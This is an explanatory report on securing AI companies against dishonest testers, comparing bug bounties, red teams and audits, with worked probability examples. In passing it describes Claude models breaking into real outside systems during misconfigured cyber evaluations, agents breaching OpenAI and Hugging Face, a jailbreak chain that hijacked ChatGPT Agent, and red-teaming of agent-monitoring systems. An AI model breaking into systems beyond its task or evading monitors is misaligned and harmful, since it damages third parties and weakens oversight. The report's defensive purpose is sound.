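With six testers, the company can do better by giving each a different pair of the four parts. There are six possible pairs, so at least one tester can see both flaws in any two-flaw attack, while each tester still knows only half the system. Attacks that need three flaws remain a problem, because the flaws will fall in three different parts 37.5% of the time (24 of 64 arrangements). An employee who already has full access can compare the testers' notes and catch some of these.

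### Limiting time and volume

A credential is a password, key or digital pass that opens a system. If a thief steals a 90-day credential at a random point in its life, it will work for another 45 days on average, compared with four hours for an eight-hour credential.

Short-lived credentials help when someone steals or shares a key, but they do very little about a tester who is dishonest from the start, because the company will issue that tester a new key every morning. The HackerOne employee was doing an authorized job and would have had a valid key every working day. Expiring keys also interrupt long automated tests and make it harder to imitate a spy who waits weeks between steps to avoid attention.

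For the most sensitive work, testers can come to the company's offices. They leave their phones outside and use supervised computers with no internet connection and no working USB ports. Staff check any notes or files before testers take them out of the room. These measures protect large files well. If the weights fill two terabytes and a tester manages to send out one gigabyte a day, copying everything would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

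A tester can memorize a training method even when working on a supervised computer. If the method is valuable and the test doesn't depend on it, the company should not give the tester access to it.

Working on site reduces what testers find, because they may have to leave their own tools behind, some of the best people won't travel or can't get a visa, and visits are short. One participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty needed 100 hours to find a flaw, which would take two and a half working weeks on site.

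### Watching the work

A log records who opened which file or ran which command, and when. The company should keep it on a separate system that testers can't alter. Logging rarely stops testers from finding flaws, so there is little reason to go without it, though reading the logs takes more work than collecting them.

Searching the records of past tests can reveal break-ins that the victims missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. These incidents were accidents, but a betrayal by a tester would leave the same kind of record.

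Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its search also overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic identified those transcripts in August, about seven months after the event. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Claude had not tried to hide in these cases, whereas a dishonest tester would try to look ordinary, as the Mythos group reportedly did.

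Anthropic concluded that monitoring the evaluations in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. It had run the tests on infrastructure that could not access its sensitive internal systems. This isolation protected Anthropic but not the organizations on the open internet.

Decoy files can raise an alarm without anyone reading every line of a log. A decoy looks valuable, such as a file named as an unreleased model's training plan, but nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. Decoys work best outside every tester's scope, because honest testers will open any inside it and waste time on them. Decoys won't catch someone who leaks only the material needed for the job, as the ransomware negotiator did. The company can also give each tester a slightly different version of real documents, so that a leaked copy identifies its source.

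Under a two-person rule, no one can complete a sensitive action alone. Copying a file out of the test network, for example, might need approval from both a tester and an employee. If one person in 1,000 is dishonest and the company pairs people at random, about one pair in a million will consist of two dishonest people.

The ransomware case shows that figure is too optimistic, because dishonest people can seek each other out. One of the conspirators joined the negotiator's firm after the scheme had begun, and another worked for a different firm, so even pairing people from separate employers would not have fully prevented collusion. Pairing people at random and changing the pairs often would make it harder.

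Requiring a second person on every step would halve the hours of testing that a budget buys. If finds grew with working hours the way Maillart and colleagues found they grow with a program's age, half the hours would produce about 66% of the finds (0.5 to the power 0.6). Testers would miss about a third of the flaws they could otherwise have found, so it makes sense to require a second person only for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

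### The findings are a target too

An attacker can use a list of unrepaired flaws to see where to break in. The HackerOne employee stole this kind of information and profited from it without needing to break into any customer's systems.

An AI company can keep findings in an encrypted database under its own control. Testers can add reports without seeing anyone else's, engineers can open only those about their own product, and the testing firm deletes its copies when the testing ends. But testers then repeat each other's work and can't build on earlier discoveries, and an engineer may fix a mistake in one product without learning that several others have it too.

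Fixing infrastructure flaws quickly is the best protection, because a stolen report loses most of its value once the flaw is fixed. But the median repair in Sridhar and Ng's data took 52 days, and a jailbreak report can stay dangerous much longer because developers can rarely fix a jailbreak completely.

### What testers miss when they can only ask questions

The simplest way to limit a tester of a model's safeguards is to allow only queries, so that the tester sees the model's answers but not its inner workings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this access is too limited for a serious audit.

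There are far too many possible requests to try them all. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, a tester who picks requests at random needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester with access to the model's internal calculations can measure how changing a request would push the model toward failure, and use that to guide the search. Testers who can train the model a little further can also check whether it has lost a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it.

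Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, such as descriptions of the training data and the results of internal tests, which help auditors decide where to look and explain failures. At DEF CON, nobody attacking the OLMo model knew that its filter only reminded the model to refuse. Anyone who could read the settings might have spotted this in minutes. Queries alone can expose such errors, as in Anthropic's first large trial, but they don't reveal the cause.

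A query-only test is realistic for judging whether an ordinary customer could jailbreak a product, because most attackers have only queries too. Deeper access may turn up flaws that no customer could exploit. But a query-only test doesn't show what an attacker who steals the weights could do, and it isn't enough for an auditor who has to judge whether a safeguard will hold against people more skilled than the testers.

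Testers can have deeper access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run their own analyses on the weights without downloading them, along with secure sites and legal duties like those of financial auditors. The higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would need arrangements like these. Building them takes engineering time, and the interface must also be tested, because a flaw in it could expose the weights.

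### Apple's alternative

All these controls assume that the company must let someone in. Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple (2024) described the design in *Private Cloud Compute*. It lets strangers check the service's infrastructure without entering Apple's network, and works roughly as follows:

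1. Apple records a digital fingerprint of each software release in a public log, to which it can add entries but not quietly change or remove them.
2. It publishes the software images, which are complete copies of what the servers run.
3. Each server uses a key built into its hardware to sign a statement of which software it has started.
4. The user's device checks that statement against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.
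5. The server deletes the request after answering, and the design gives Apple's staff no way to log in and look at it.

*Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a research environment that Apple released. Anyone with a suitable Mac can use it to run the server software with demonstration models, modify the software and look for flaws. Apple offered up to $1 million for an attack that runs arbitrary code on the service, ten times OpenAI's maximum before bonuses.

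Vetting matters much less here because a dishonest researcher gets only what Apple has given everyone, so there is no individual access to revoke. That researcher could still find and sell a flaw, but honest researchers have the same material and may find it first.

Users still have to trust some things that outsiders can't easily check. The signed statements are reliable only if the hardware that makes them is secure, and the log shows which software a server runs but not whether that software has flaws. Apple published source code for only some components, so researchers have to work out much of the rest from the compiled programs. Apple also gave itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, so a device could accept software before outsiders had seen it.

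### What an AI company could open

An AI company could copy this design for software whose security doesn't depend on keeping the code secret.

| Part | Could strangers inspect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that receives, encrypts and deletes customers' conversations | Yes | Strangers learn how it works but see no conversations |
| Software that prevents people from copying the weights | Mostly | Its strength should come from secret keys, not a secret design |
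| Software that confines AI agents while they work | Yes | Testers can run their own copy with any model |
| Software that runs the model efficiently | Partly | It may reveal methods that rivals would want |
| Classifiers that screen requests | Only by queries | With a private copy, attackers could rehearse without limits and unseen |
| Weights, training methods and user data | No | Copying or reading them is the harm itself |
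| The live training cluster | No | Careless testing could interrupt a costly run |

The second row matters most for the weights. A company could publish the program that guards them and invite anyone to attack it on their own computer, with random numbers in place of the weights. Outsiders would then have tested the program before any vetted tester got access to the real system. Their tests would not show whether the company had installed the program correctly, or whether someone had left a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

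Apple's promise about conversations would be harder for an AI company to make. Anthropic disrupted state and criminal cyber operations partly because it could see how people were using Claude. Outsiders could confirm that a sealed server contained classifiers, but investigators could not later read a suspicious conversation. A company will therefore have to accept either weaker privacy or less thorough investigations of misuse.

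### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether an intruder on its office network could copy a model's weights. The test covers infrastructure, so the testers don't need to use the model. The company hires six screened testers for four weeks. Its engineers build copies of four systems: staff logins, the code repository, the training cluster and the weight store. The copied weight store contains two terabytes of random numbers instead of real weights. Each tester gets a different pair of systems.

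The testers work in a supervised room, with keys that expire every evening. On the fourth day, the tester who can see both staff logins and the weight store finds that a backup account has a weak password and can read everything in the store, and starts copying the weights. A limit on outgoing data stops the transfer after one gigabyte, but the security team doesn't get an alert for 40 minutes. The company now has to fix both the backup account and the slow alert. The report goes into an encrypted database that four employees can open.

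On the ninth day, another tester opens a decoy in a folder outside both assigned systems. The security team suspends the tester's access within minutes, then checks the log and finds that the tester had browsed that folder for two hours before the alarm. All the files there are fakes. The tester claims to have been following a lead, which may be true.

The company can't tell whether the tester is dishonest, so it removes them from the work. It changes every real password the tester could have inferred from the copy and moves the three flaws they reported to the front of the repair queue. At worst, a dishonest person has left knowing the layout of half the copied network and three flaws that will soon be fixed. The company also loses four days of testing on one pair of systems while it brings in a replacement.

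In the third week, employees repeat the successful attacks on the real network while the testers watch and direct them. The weak backup password works there too. With it, the employees find an old set of weights on a server that the engineers had left out of the copy. They stop once they confirm that the file is readable. Tests on the copy alone would have missed this file, and the employees found it without any outsider touching the real weights.

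The company spends the fourth week on repairs and retesting. It then closes the accounts, wipes the machines and gives the testing firm a short summary without technical details. It still doesn't know whether the dismissed tester was dishonest. If the tester was telling the truth, the company has lost someone curious and probably useful, and the other five may be slower to follow an odd lead next time.

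## What can a hired red team find that a bounty cannot?

A bug bounty pays for individual flaws, while a red team works toward a goal, such as copying a model's weights unnoticed, and may combine several minor flaws to reach it. If the contract allows, the testers may also use methods that bounty rules usually forbid, such as phoning an employee under a false name or trying to walk into an office. Red teams mainly test infrastructure, although government institutes have used similar methods on models' safeguards.

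Financial regulators have published the most detailed procedures for this kind of work, and an AI company could copy most of them.

### How a bank's test runs

British regulators run a program called CBEST, in which hired testers attack the working systems of banks, insurers and other large financial firms. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the program's tenth anniversary. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts these live attacks with the American preference for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

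The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, divides a test into four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. Although the third phase is called penetration testing, the testers pursue goals as a red team does.

A test begins with an agreement on which services matter most and what would count as a successful attack. A successful attack might be sending a false payment at a bank, or copying the weights, altering the training data or reading customers' conversations at an AI company. Under the EU's rules, the scenarios together must cover theft of information, tampering with it and disruption of service. An AI company that followed the same rule would have to test for poisoned training data as well as stolen weights.

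Threat-intelligence specialists then work out who would attack this firm, and how. In TIBER-EU this takes about five weeks. The specialists start with an overview of threats to the industry and add what an outsider could learn about the firm, such as which of its systems can be reached from the internet. They turn this into a few realistic scenarios, which the testers use to write their plan. Without this step, testers would tend to use the methods they know best.

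The rules of engagement state which systems are off limits, what testers may do to staff, how they must handle any data they reach and who can order them to stop. These limits matter because the systems are live. An AI company could, for example, let testers prove that they can read the weights but forbid them to move a copy.

Only a few employees, the control group, know that a test is under way. If the security team knew, it would watch more closely than usual, and the test would not show how well it normally detects attacks. British regulators protect this secrecy even in STAR-FS, a sister scheme for a wider range of firms. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024) delays an optional review of the firm's own intelligence work until after the attack, so that questions about it don't alert other staff to the test.

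Companies are reluctant to open sensitive systems to a bounty partly because a real intruder can look like a tester. The control group also solves this problem. A red team has a few known members who log what they do and when, so if an alarm goes off, the control group can check the log and find out within minutes whether the testers caused it.

The EU's rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing, which gives the testers time to move slowly and wait between steps, as a careful intruder would. If they get stuck, the control group can help them, for example by giving them a working employee account, so that they can still test the later stages of the attack.

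After a red team exercise, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, step by step. They check whether any system recorded each step, whether it set off an alarm and whether anyone responded. The EU's deadlines are four weeks for the testers' report and ten weeks for the joint review. A bounty hunter rarely gets to review an attack with the people who should have caught it.

The firm then repairs what the testers found, and someone repeats the attack to see whether it still works. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) advises firms to check that a fix reduces their exposure, not just that it has been installed. Companies can easily skip this check. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes an internal security drive that mobilized more than 250 people, and cautions that marking a finding as complete does not mean anyone independently verified the deployed fix.

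### Chains of small flaws

Bounties pay for flaws one at a time, so a minor flaw earns a small reward even if it would be dangerous in combination with another. A system with 30 minor flaws has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. Most are harmless, and bounty hunters have little reason to check them if each flaw pays $200 on its own. A red team has to reach its goal, so it has a strong reason to look for combinations.

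In July 2025, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's team found two new software flaws but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent's behavior. The full chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

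This chain combined infrastructure flaws with a flaw in a model's behavior, and the team needed experts in both. A bounty program that requires a working demonstration, as Anthropic's does, would probably have rejected either software flaw alone. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

Bounty hunters do sometimes find chains, and the best example is the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI. Their own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), dates the break-in to July 25, 2026, and describes reaching the company's internal code less than 72 hours after the first discovery. They proved their access by submitting a harmless proposed change to the code, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after their first report.

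But part of the chain ran through OpenAI's community forum, which another company hosts and which OpenAI's bounty excluded. When OpenAI paid the $6,500 reward in September, it said the money was for the flaw in its own systems, not for what the researchers had done to the forum. A hunter who followed the rules strictly would have missed the attack. A hired team could have asked the forum's host for permission in advance. The EU's rules for banks also allow several firms to share a test of a supplier they all use.

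Real attacks also cross company boundaries. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes how a group of AI agents got into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents combined previously unknown flaws with login details leaked online. A bounty limited to one company's products would give testers no reason to look for a path like that, and might not protect them if they did.

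### Does anyone notice?

A bounty report identifies a vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether the company's security team would have noticed an attacker exploiting it. Bounty hunters have no need to hide, and they usually stop long before they reach anything that would set off a serious alarm.

Detection matters because an attack with many steps gives defenders many chances to notice it. If an attacker needs eight steps to reach the weights and the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one about 34% of the time. Better monitoring that raises the chance to 20% per step would raise that figure to 83% without fixing any flaws. This assumes that the chances are independent and that the defenders act before the attacker finishes, and only a live test can show how quickly they act.

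British banks still have trouble detecting attacks. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) explains that live tests assess how well firms detect and respond to simulated attacks. In the 13 tests the Bank covered in 2025, some firms had badly tuned alarms and missed the early stages of the attack. Others could not tell when testers were taking data out, or let them hide in traffic that looked legitimate. An AI company with the same weaknesses could lose terabytes of model weights before anyone noticed.

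The 13 tests recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 each. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as gaining higher privileges, so a single break-in can include several. The total also depends on how thoroughly each team wrote up its work. The figures don't show how severe the attacks were or how many reached their goal, so they are weak evidence about how secure the banks are. They do show that skilled testers can still get far into the systems of large, strictly regulated firms.

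The same review found that firms rated their threat-intelligence work above their own targets in every category. This is a good reason to be wary of a company's own account of how prepared it is, although the ratings don't directly contradict the tests, since a firm can study attackers well and still configure its servers badly.

### Deceiving staff and entering buildings

Attackers often find it easier to persuade an employee than to break into a computer. In the 2025 CBEST tests, some helpdesks did little or nothing to confirm who was calling, so testers could use fraudulently obtained credentials to get further in. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Testers also found useful details in job descriptions and on social media. In the report on the tests, the National Cyber Security Centre says the criminal group Scattered Spider has talked helpdesks into resetting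 passwords.

A company can't sensibly invite the public to try deceiving its staff. Hundreds of strangers would call the helpdesk with false stories, staff couldn't tell which callers were criminals, and some testers would frighten or harass people. With a red team, the company can limit the deception to a few agreed stories, a few weeks and a few known testers. It can also forbid threats and any approach to employees' families.

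A hired red team can also test physical security. A tester may try to follow an employee through a locked door or leave a small device in a meeting room, while carrying a signed letter authorizing the test and the phone number of someone in the control group. Bounty hunters who did this would risk arrest. These tests matter for AI companies because weights and training secrets are stored on physical machines, and a secure network won't help much if a visitor can reach an unlocked computer.

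Red team tests that deceive employees cause some loss of trust. An employee who let a tester in may feel humiliated, and staff who expect tricks may become slower to help colleagues. A company can reduce the damage by reporting how many people were deceived without naming them.

### RAND's advice for each security level

RAND recommends tougher testing at each of its five security levels, and each level includes the measures below it.

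| Level | Recommended testing |
|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside firm reviews the system and tries to break in before the company considers it secure; the company also runs a bug bounty |
| SL3 | An elite, well-funded outside team gets the design, the code, employee credentials and other access it asks for; testers also try to enter buildings |
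| SL4 | The outside team has a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services; testers attack the physical protection around the weights and try to get data out from beside them |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists searches constantly for unknown flaws that might affect the system |

The biggest change comes at SL3. At SL2, testers check whether a stranger can break in, but by SL3 RAND assumes the attacker may be an employee, may know of a flaw that nobody else does, or may understand the system better than its developers. Giving testers the code and a staff account is an easy way to imitate those advantages.

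RAND also wants companies to have two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Testers should attack each layer separately, and the company should treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

Attacking each layer separately is worth the trouble because it can reveal holes that testers starting from outside would not reach. Suppose each of two layers has an independent 30% chance of containing a hole that the testers can find. Testers who start from outside will get through both layers only 9% of the time. In 70% of cases, the outer layer will stop them and the company will learn nothing about the inner one. Testers who attack the layers separately will find at least one hole 51% of the time.

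At SL4, RAND says that third parties should never have access to the weights or the protected area around them, yet it also recommends that experienced red teams test that area. A company can follow both recommendations if its employees carry out the last steps of the test under the outside testers' direction.

For SL4, RAND also suggests a test that needs no outsiders once it is set up. Software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it succeeds, the company knows the area is not properly isolated.

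### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI has named three outside firms that test its infrastructure. It announced the first, SpecterOps, in March 2025. OpenAI said SpecterOps's simulated attacks would improve its detection and response as well as uncover flaws, but it gave no findings. SpecterOps also helps OpenAI develop training to improve its models' security skills, so it has a second business relationship with the company it tests.

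On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defenses. This kind of cooperation can uncover many flaws quickly, because the testers can ask an engineer how something works instead of spending days guessing. It is less useful for measuring how well defenders detect attacks if they know about the attacks in advance.

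Four days later, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron, the company whose researchers had broken in that summer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026), the work will examine whether OpenAI's systems stay secure when they interact with outside services. The July attack had used that kind of connection. This is a sensible use of a bounty, which can help a company choose testers to hire as well as find flaws to fix.

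The evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two outside researchers with three weeks of deep access found gaps, and that OpenAI changed its practice.

For safeguards, the most detailed public account concerns the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Like CAISI, it works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement. In May 2025 it began looking for universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave its testers much more than a customer would have:

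- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- the ability to switch off some protections and test the others alone

The two teams met roughly every week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the complete product, where the institute found settings that let harmful material in or out without any check.

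By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers still found universal jailbreaks, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, and an ordinary attacker would probably lose the account before succeeding. But a determined attacker could spread the work over many accounts, so this protection depends on OpenAI's ability to connect warnings across accounts.

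OpenAI wrote this account, and it doesn't say how many attacks failed or how long the successful ones took. Anthropic's published bounty results include better numbers for judging a safeguard. But the institute's work is more useful for understanding why safeguards fail, because bounty participants could not read the monitor's reasoning or test one protection at a time.

### Where red teams fall short

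A hired red team's main weakness is its size. Six testers working for 12 weeks put in 72 person-weeks. RAND describes a criminal syndicate as ten professionals working for several months, which is about 130 person-weeks if "several" means three. A leading state service in a standard operation has 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, more than 70 times the testers' total. The testers' access to the code and head start make up an unknown part of the gap.

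A small team also leaves most routes untried. Suppose ten routes might lead to the weights, two of them are open, and the team has time to try three at random. It will miss both open routes about 47% of the time. If a second team makes its own random choice, the chance that both teams miss falls to about 22%. If the same firm returns and tries the same three routes, the chance stays near 47%. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST tests for this reason, and regulators will question those that don't. But each new team means more outsiders learn how the defenses work.

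Private testers can't legally do some of what a state can, such as bribe an engineer, tap a private phone or spend five years placing an agent in the company. The control group can give them the result of such an operation, for instance by asking one trusted employee to play the traitor. This shows what a traitor could take, but not how likely a real employee would be to accept an offer. A team of former intelligence officers will know how a state intelligence service operates but won't have its stock of undisclosed flaws.

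Clients usually set the scope of a red-team test, and some leave out the systems they are most worried about. They may have a good reason, such as protecting a training run that a mistake could ruin. In finance, regulators take part in the test, and under DORA the authorities must approve its scope. An AI company that commissions its own red team has no comparable check, so its claim to have passed means little unless it also says what it excluded.

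Tests also go out of date. A commentator quoted by the trade magazine Professional Security called CBEST's tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued that they should supplement a firm's continuous testing of its own controls. The objection applies more strongly to AI companies, which change their products and internal tools every week. OpenAI's continuous arrangement with SpecterOps helps, as long as the testers keep looking in new places.

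Finally, outsiders learn very little about what red teams find. A full report would help attackers, at least until the company had fixed everything in it, but companies could publish totals, as CBEST does. Even in finance, that took years. Until 2023, regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms, according to the law firm Linklaters. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, says the latest review is the first to be published in full. It names no firms. There are no equivalent public figures for OpenAI's work with SpecterOps.

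The table compares typical versions of the main methods, though a contract can change almost any entry.

| | Open bounty | Private bounty | Red team | Security audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many testers with varied skills, but mostly on public products | Fewer testers; can include unreleased products | A few routes to a few goals | Many controls and records, within the agreed standard |
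| Depth | Usually single flaws; testers must stop early | Deeper, if testers get extra access and time | Full chains, detection, staff and buildings | Deep on records and settings; often no attempt to break in |
| Cost | Rewards for valid reports, plus triage of many bad ones | Higher rewards and vetting, less triage | High fees whether or not the testers succeed, plus staff time | Fees, plus staff time to gather evidence |
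| Leak risk | Low, since testers start with public access | Moderate; grows with the number of testers and their access | High for each tester, but few testers | Moderate to high, since assessors may see confidential records |
| What the public learns | Rules and rewards; sometimes individual flaws after a fix | Usually totals, if anything | Often only that a test took place | Often a certificate or summary |

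## How can anyone check that the auditors were competent, honest and independent?

Outside testers may report no serious flaws because the system is secure, or because they lacked skill, had too little access, or toned down their conclusions to please the client, and readers can rarely tell which from the report alone.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. A clean report from a team that would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time cuts that chance to about 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. If the first team reported only half of the serious flaws it found, its clean report would cut the chance only to 38%.

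### Planting known flaws

The most direct test of a team's skill is to hide flaws in the system and count how many the team finds. Suppose engineers plant 20 flaws in a copy of a company's network, and the testers find 12 of them, along with 18 real ones. A detection rate of 60% suggests that the copy contained about 30 real flaws (18 ÷ 0.6), so the testers missed about 12. But with only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real flaws between 22 and 50.

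The estimate is also accurate only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. Engineers can easily plant a weak password, but they will struggle to invent the kind of subtle flaw they have overlooked for years. Testers will therefore tend to find a larger share of the planted flaws than of the real ones, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. One partial remedy is to undo some old repairs on the copy, which brings back real flaws that once escaped notice.

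A company that wants a flattering result could plant obvious flaws or tell the testers where to look. Someone independent should choose the flaws and keep the list secret until the testers submit their report.

The equivalent test for a model's safeguards is to switch off one protection and see whether the testers notice. This happened by accident at DEF CON, where the OLMo filter was misconfigured. Participants didn't identify the cause, but they could only send requests, so this probably reflects their limited access more than their skill.

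Planted flaws can also expose dishonesty. If the testers logged a planted flaw but the final report omits it or lists it as minor, someone softened the report.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can make a similar estimate without planting anything if it hires two teams, keeps them apart and compares their lists. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

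Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and six are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the system, its 20 finds imply a total of 50:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), which leaves about 21 of the estimated 50 undiscovered. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six matches. With four matches, the estimated total would be 75. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total from 50 to 47, with a 95% interval that reaches about 67.

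A worse problem arises when both teams look in the same easy places. If a system has 20 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, team A might find 16 easy flaws and four hard ones, while team B finds 12 easy and three hard. The totals are again 20 and 15, but now about ten flaws will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 30, which would leave only five flaws to find, when 95 actually remain.

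Evidence from web browsers suggests that this worry is realistic. Atefi and colleagues found a low rediscovery rate, about 9%, which suggests that many flaws remain. But rediscoveries clustered soon after the first report, so some flaws are probably much easier to find than others. The formula tends to underestimate the total when flaws differ in this way.

The formula could also give too high a total if the two teams work as differently as the browser makers' staff and outside testers did, because they would find few of the same flaws. A company should therefore give both teams the same scope and enough time to search beyond the obvious places. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

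The method works better for infrastructure than for safeguards, because it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. It also fails when the lists have no entries in common, as with Anthropic's two-stage classifier, where only the experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks.

### Four levels of assurance

Planted flaws and second teams show how well testers search the systems they can see, but not whether the company kept anything from them. Brundage and colleagues address this problem in their January 2026 proposal, which covers both infrastructure and safeguards. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

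| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors take on trust | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | The areas they sample are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
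| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors send requests to several versions of a model, switch some safeguards on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can spot an obvious gap between a company's policies and its paperwork, but they can't tell whether the paperwork matches what staff do.

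Auditors at AAL-2 gather more of the evidence themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks should reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but could miss a training run that the company concealed.

AAL-3 gives auditors authority to examine any system or decision, and a separate oversight body can inspect the audit. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and several teams that share no dependencies. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

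Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, and their estimated dates for reaching them depend on large investments starting soon. The main difficulty is proving that auditors have missed nothing, because an employee can carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick or turn off a safety feature in moments. To catch this, auditors would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power and give insiders a reason to report problems. Researchers have tested ways for auditors to examine a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

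The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some real tests don't fit the scale neatly. In METR's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, two researchers had the deep access expected at a higher level, but for only three weeks.

An accurate audit can also mislead people who apply it to something the auditors never examined. For example, a company may protect its public product well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. A favorable report on the product would be accurate but would not cover the risk that someone steals the weights.

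### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation program. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in fields such as information security or biosecurity. Firms would qualify based on their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so auditors could draw on university researchers.

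Auditors who are capable enough to be accredited can still do a particular audit badly, so the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors." It is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who break the rules. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. To keep the body independent, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint them.

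Random inspections deter bad work only if auditors expect to face one. If an inspection body repeats 5% of audits, a firm that does 20 a year has a 64% chance of at least one inspection, but a firm that does three has a 14% chance. Because there are only a few leading AI companies, the body would have to inspect most of their audits to deter bad work.

The PCAOB's record is a reason to expect only modest results from overseeing auditors, because an overseer can find failures without ending them. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors neglecting details or following procedures without thinking about the larger risk.

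### Who pays the auditor

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had strong reasons to keep its client happy, since Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The consulting work also meant that Andersen was judging arrangements it had helped to design. The risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts, although the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, cites the firm's collapse in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as evidence that auditors stake their reputations on their work.

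OpenAI's dual relationship with SpecterOps raises a similar concern. Nothing suggests that it has influenced the findings, but outsiders cannot check.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, is an example from product safety. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and Boeing ended up certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

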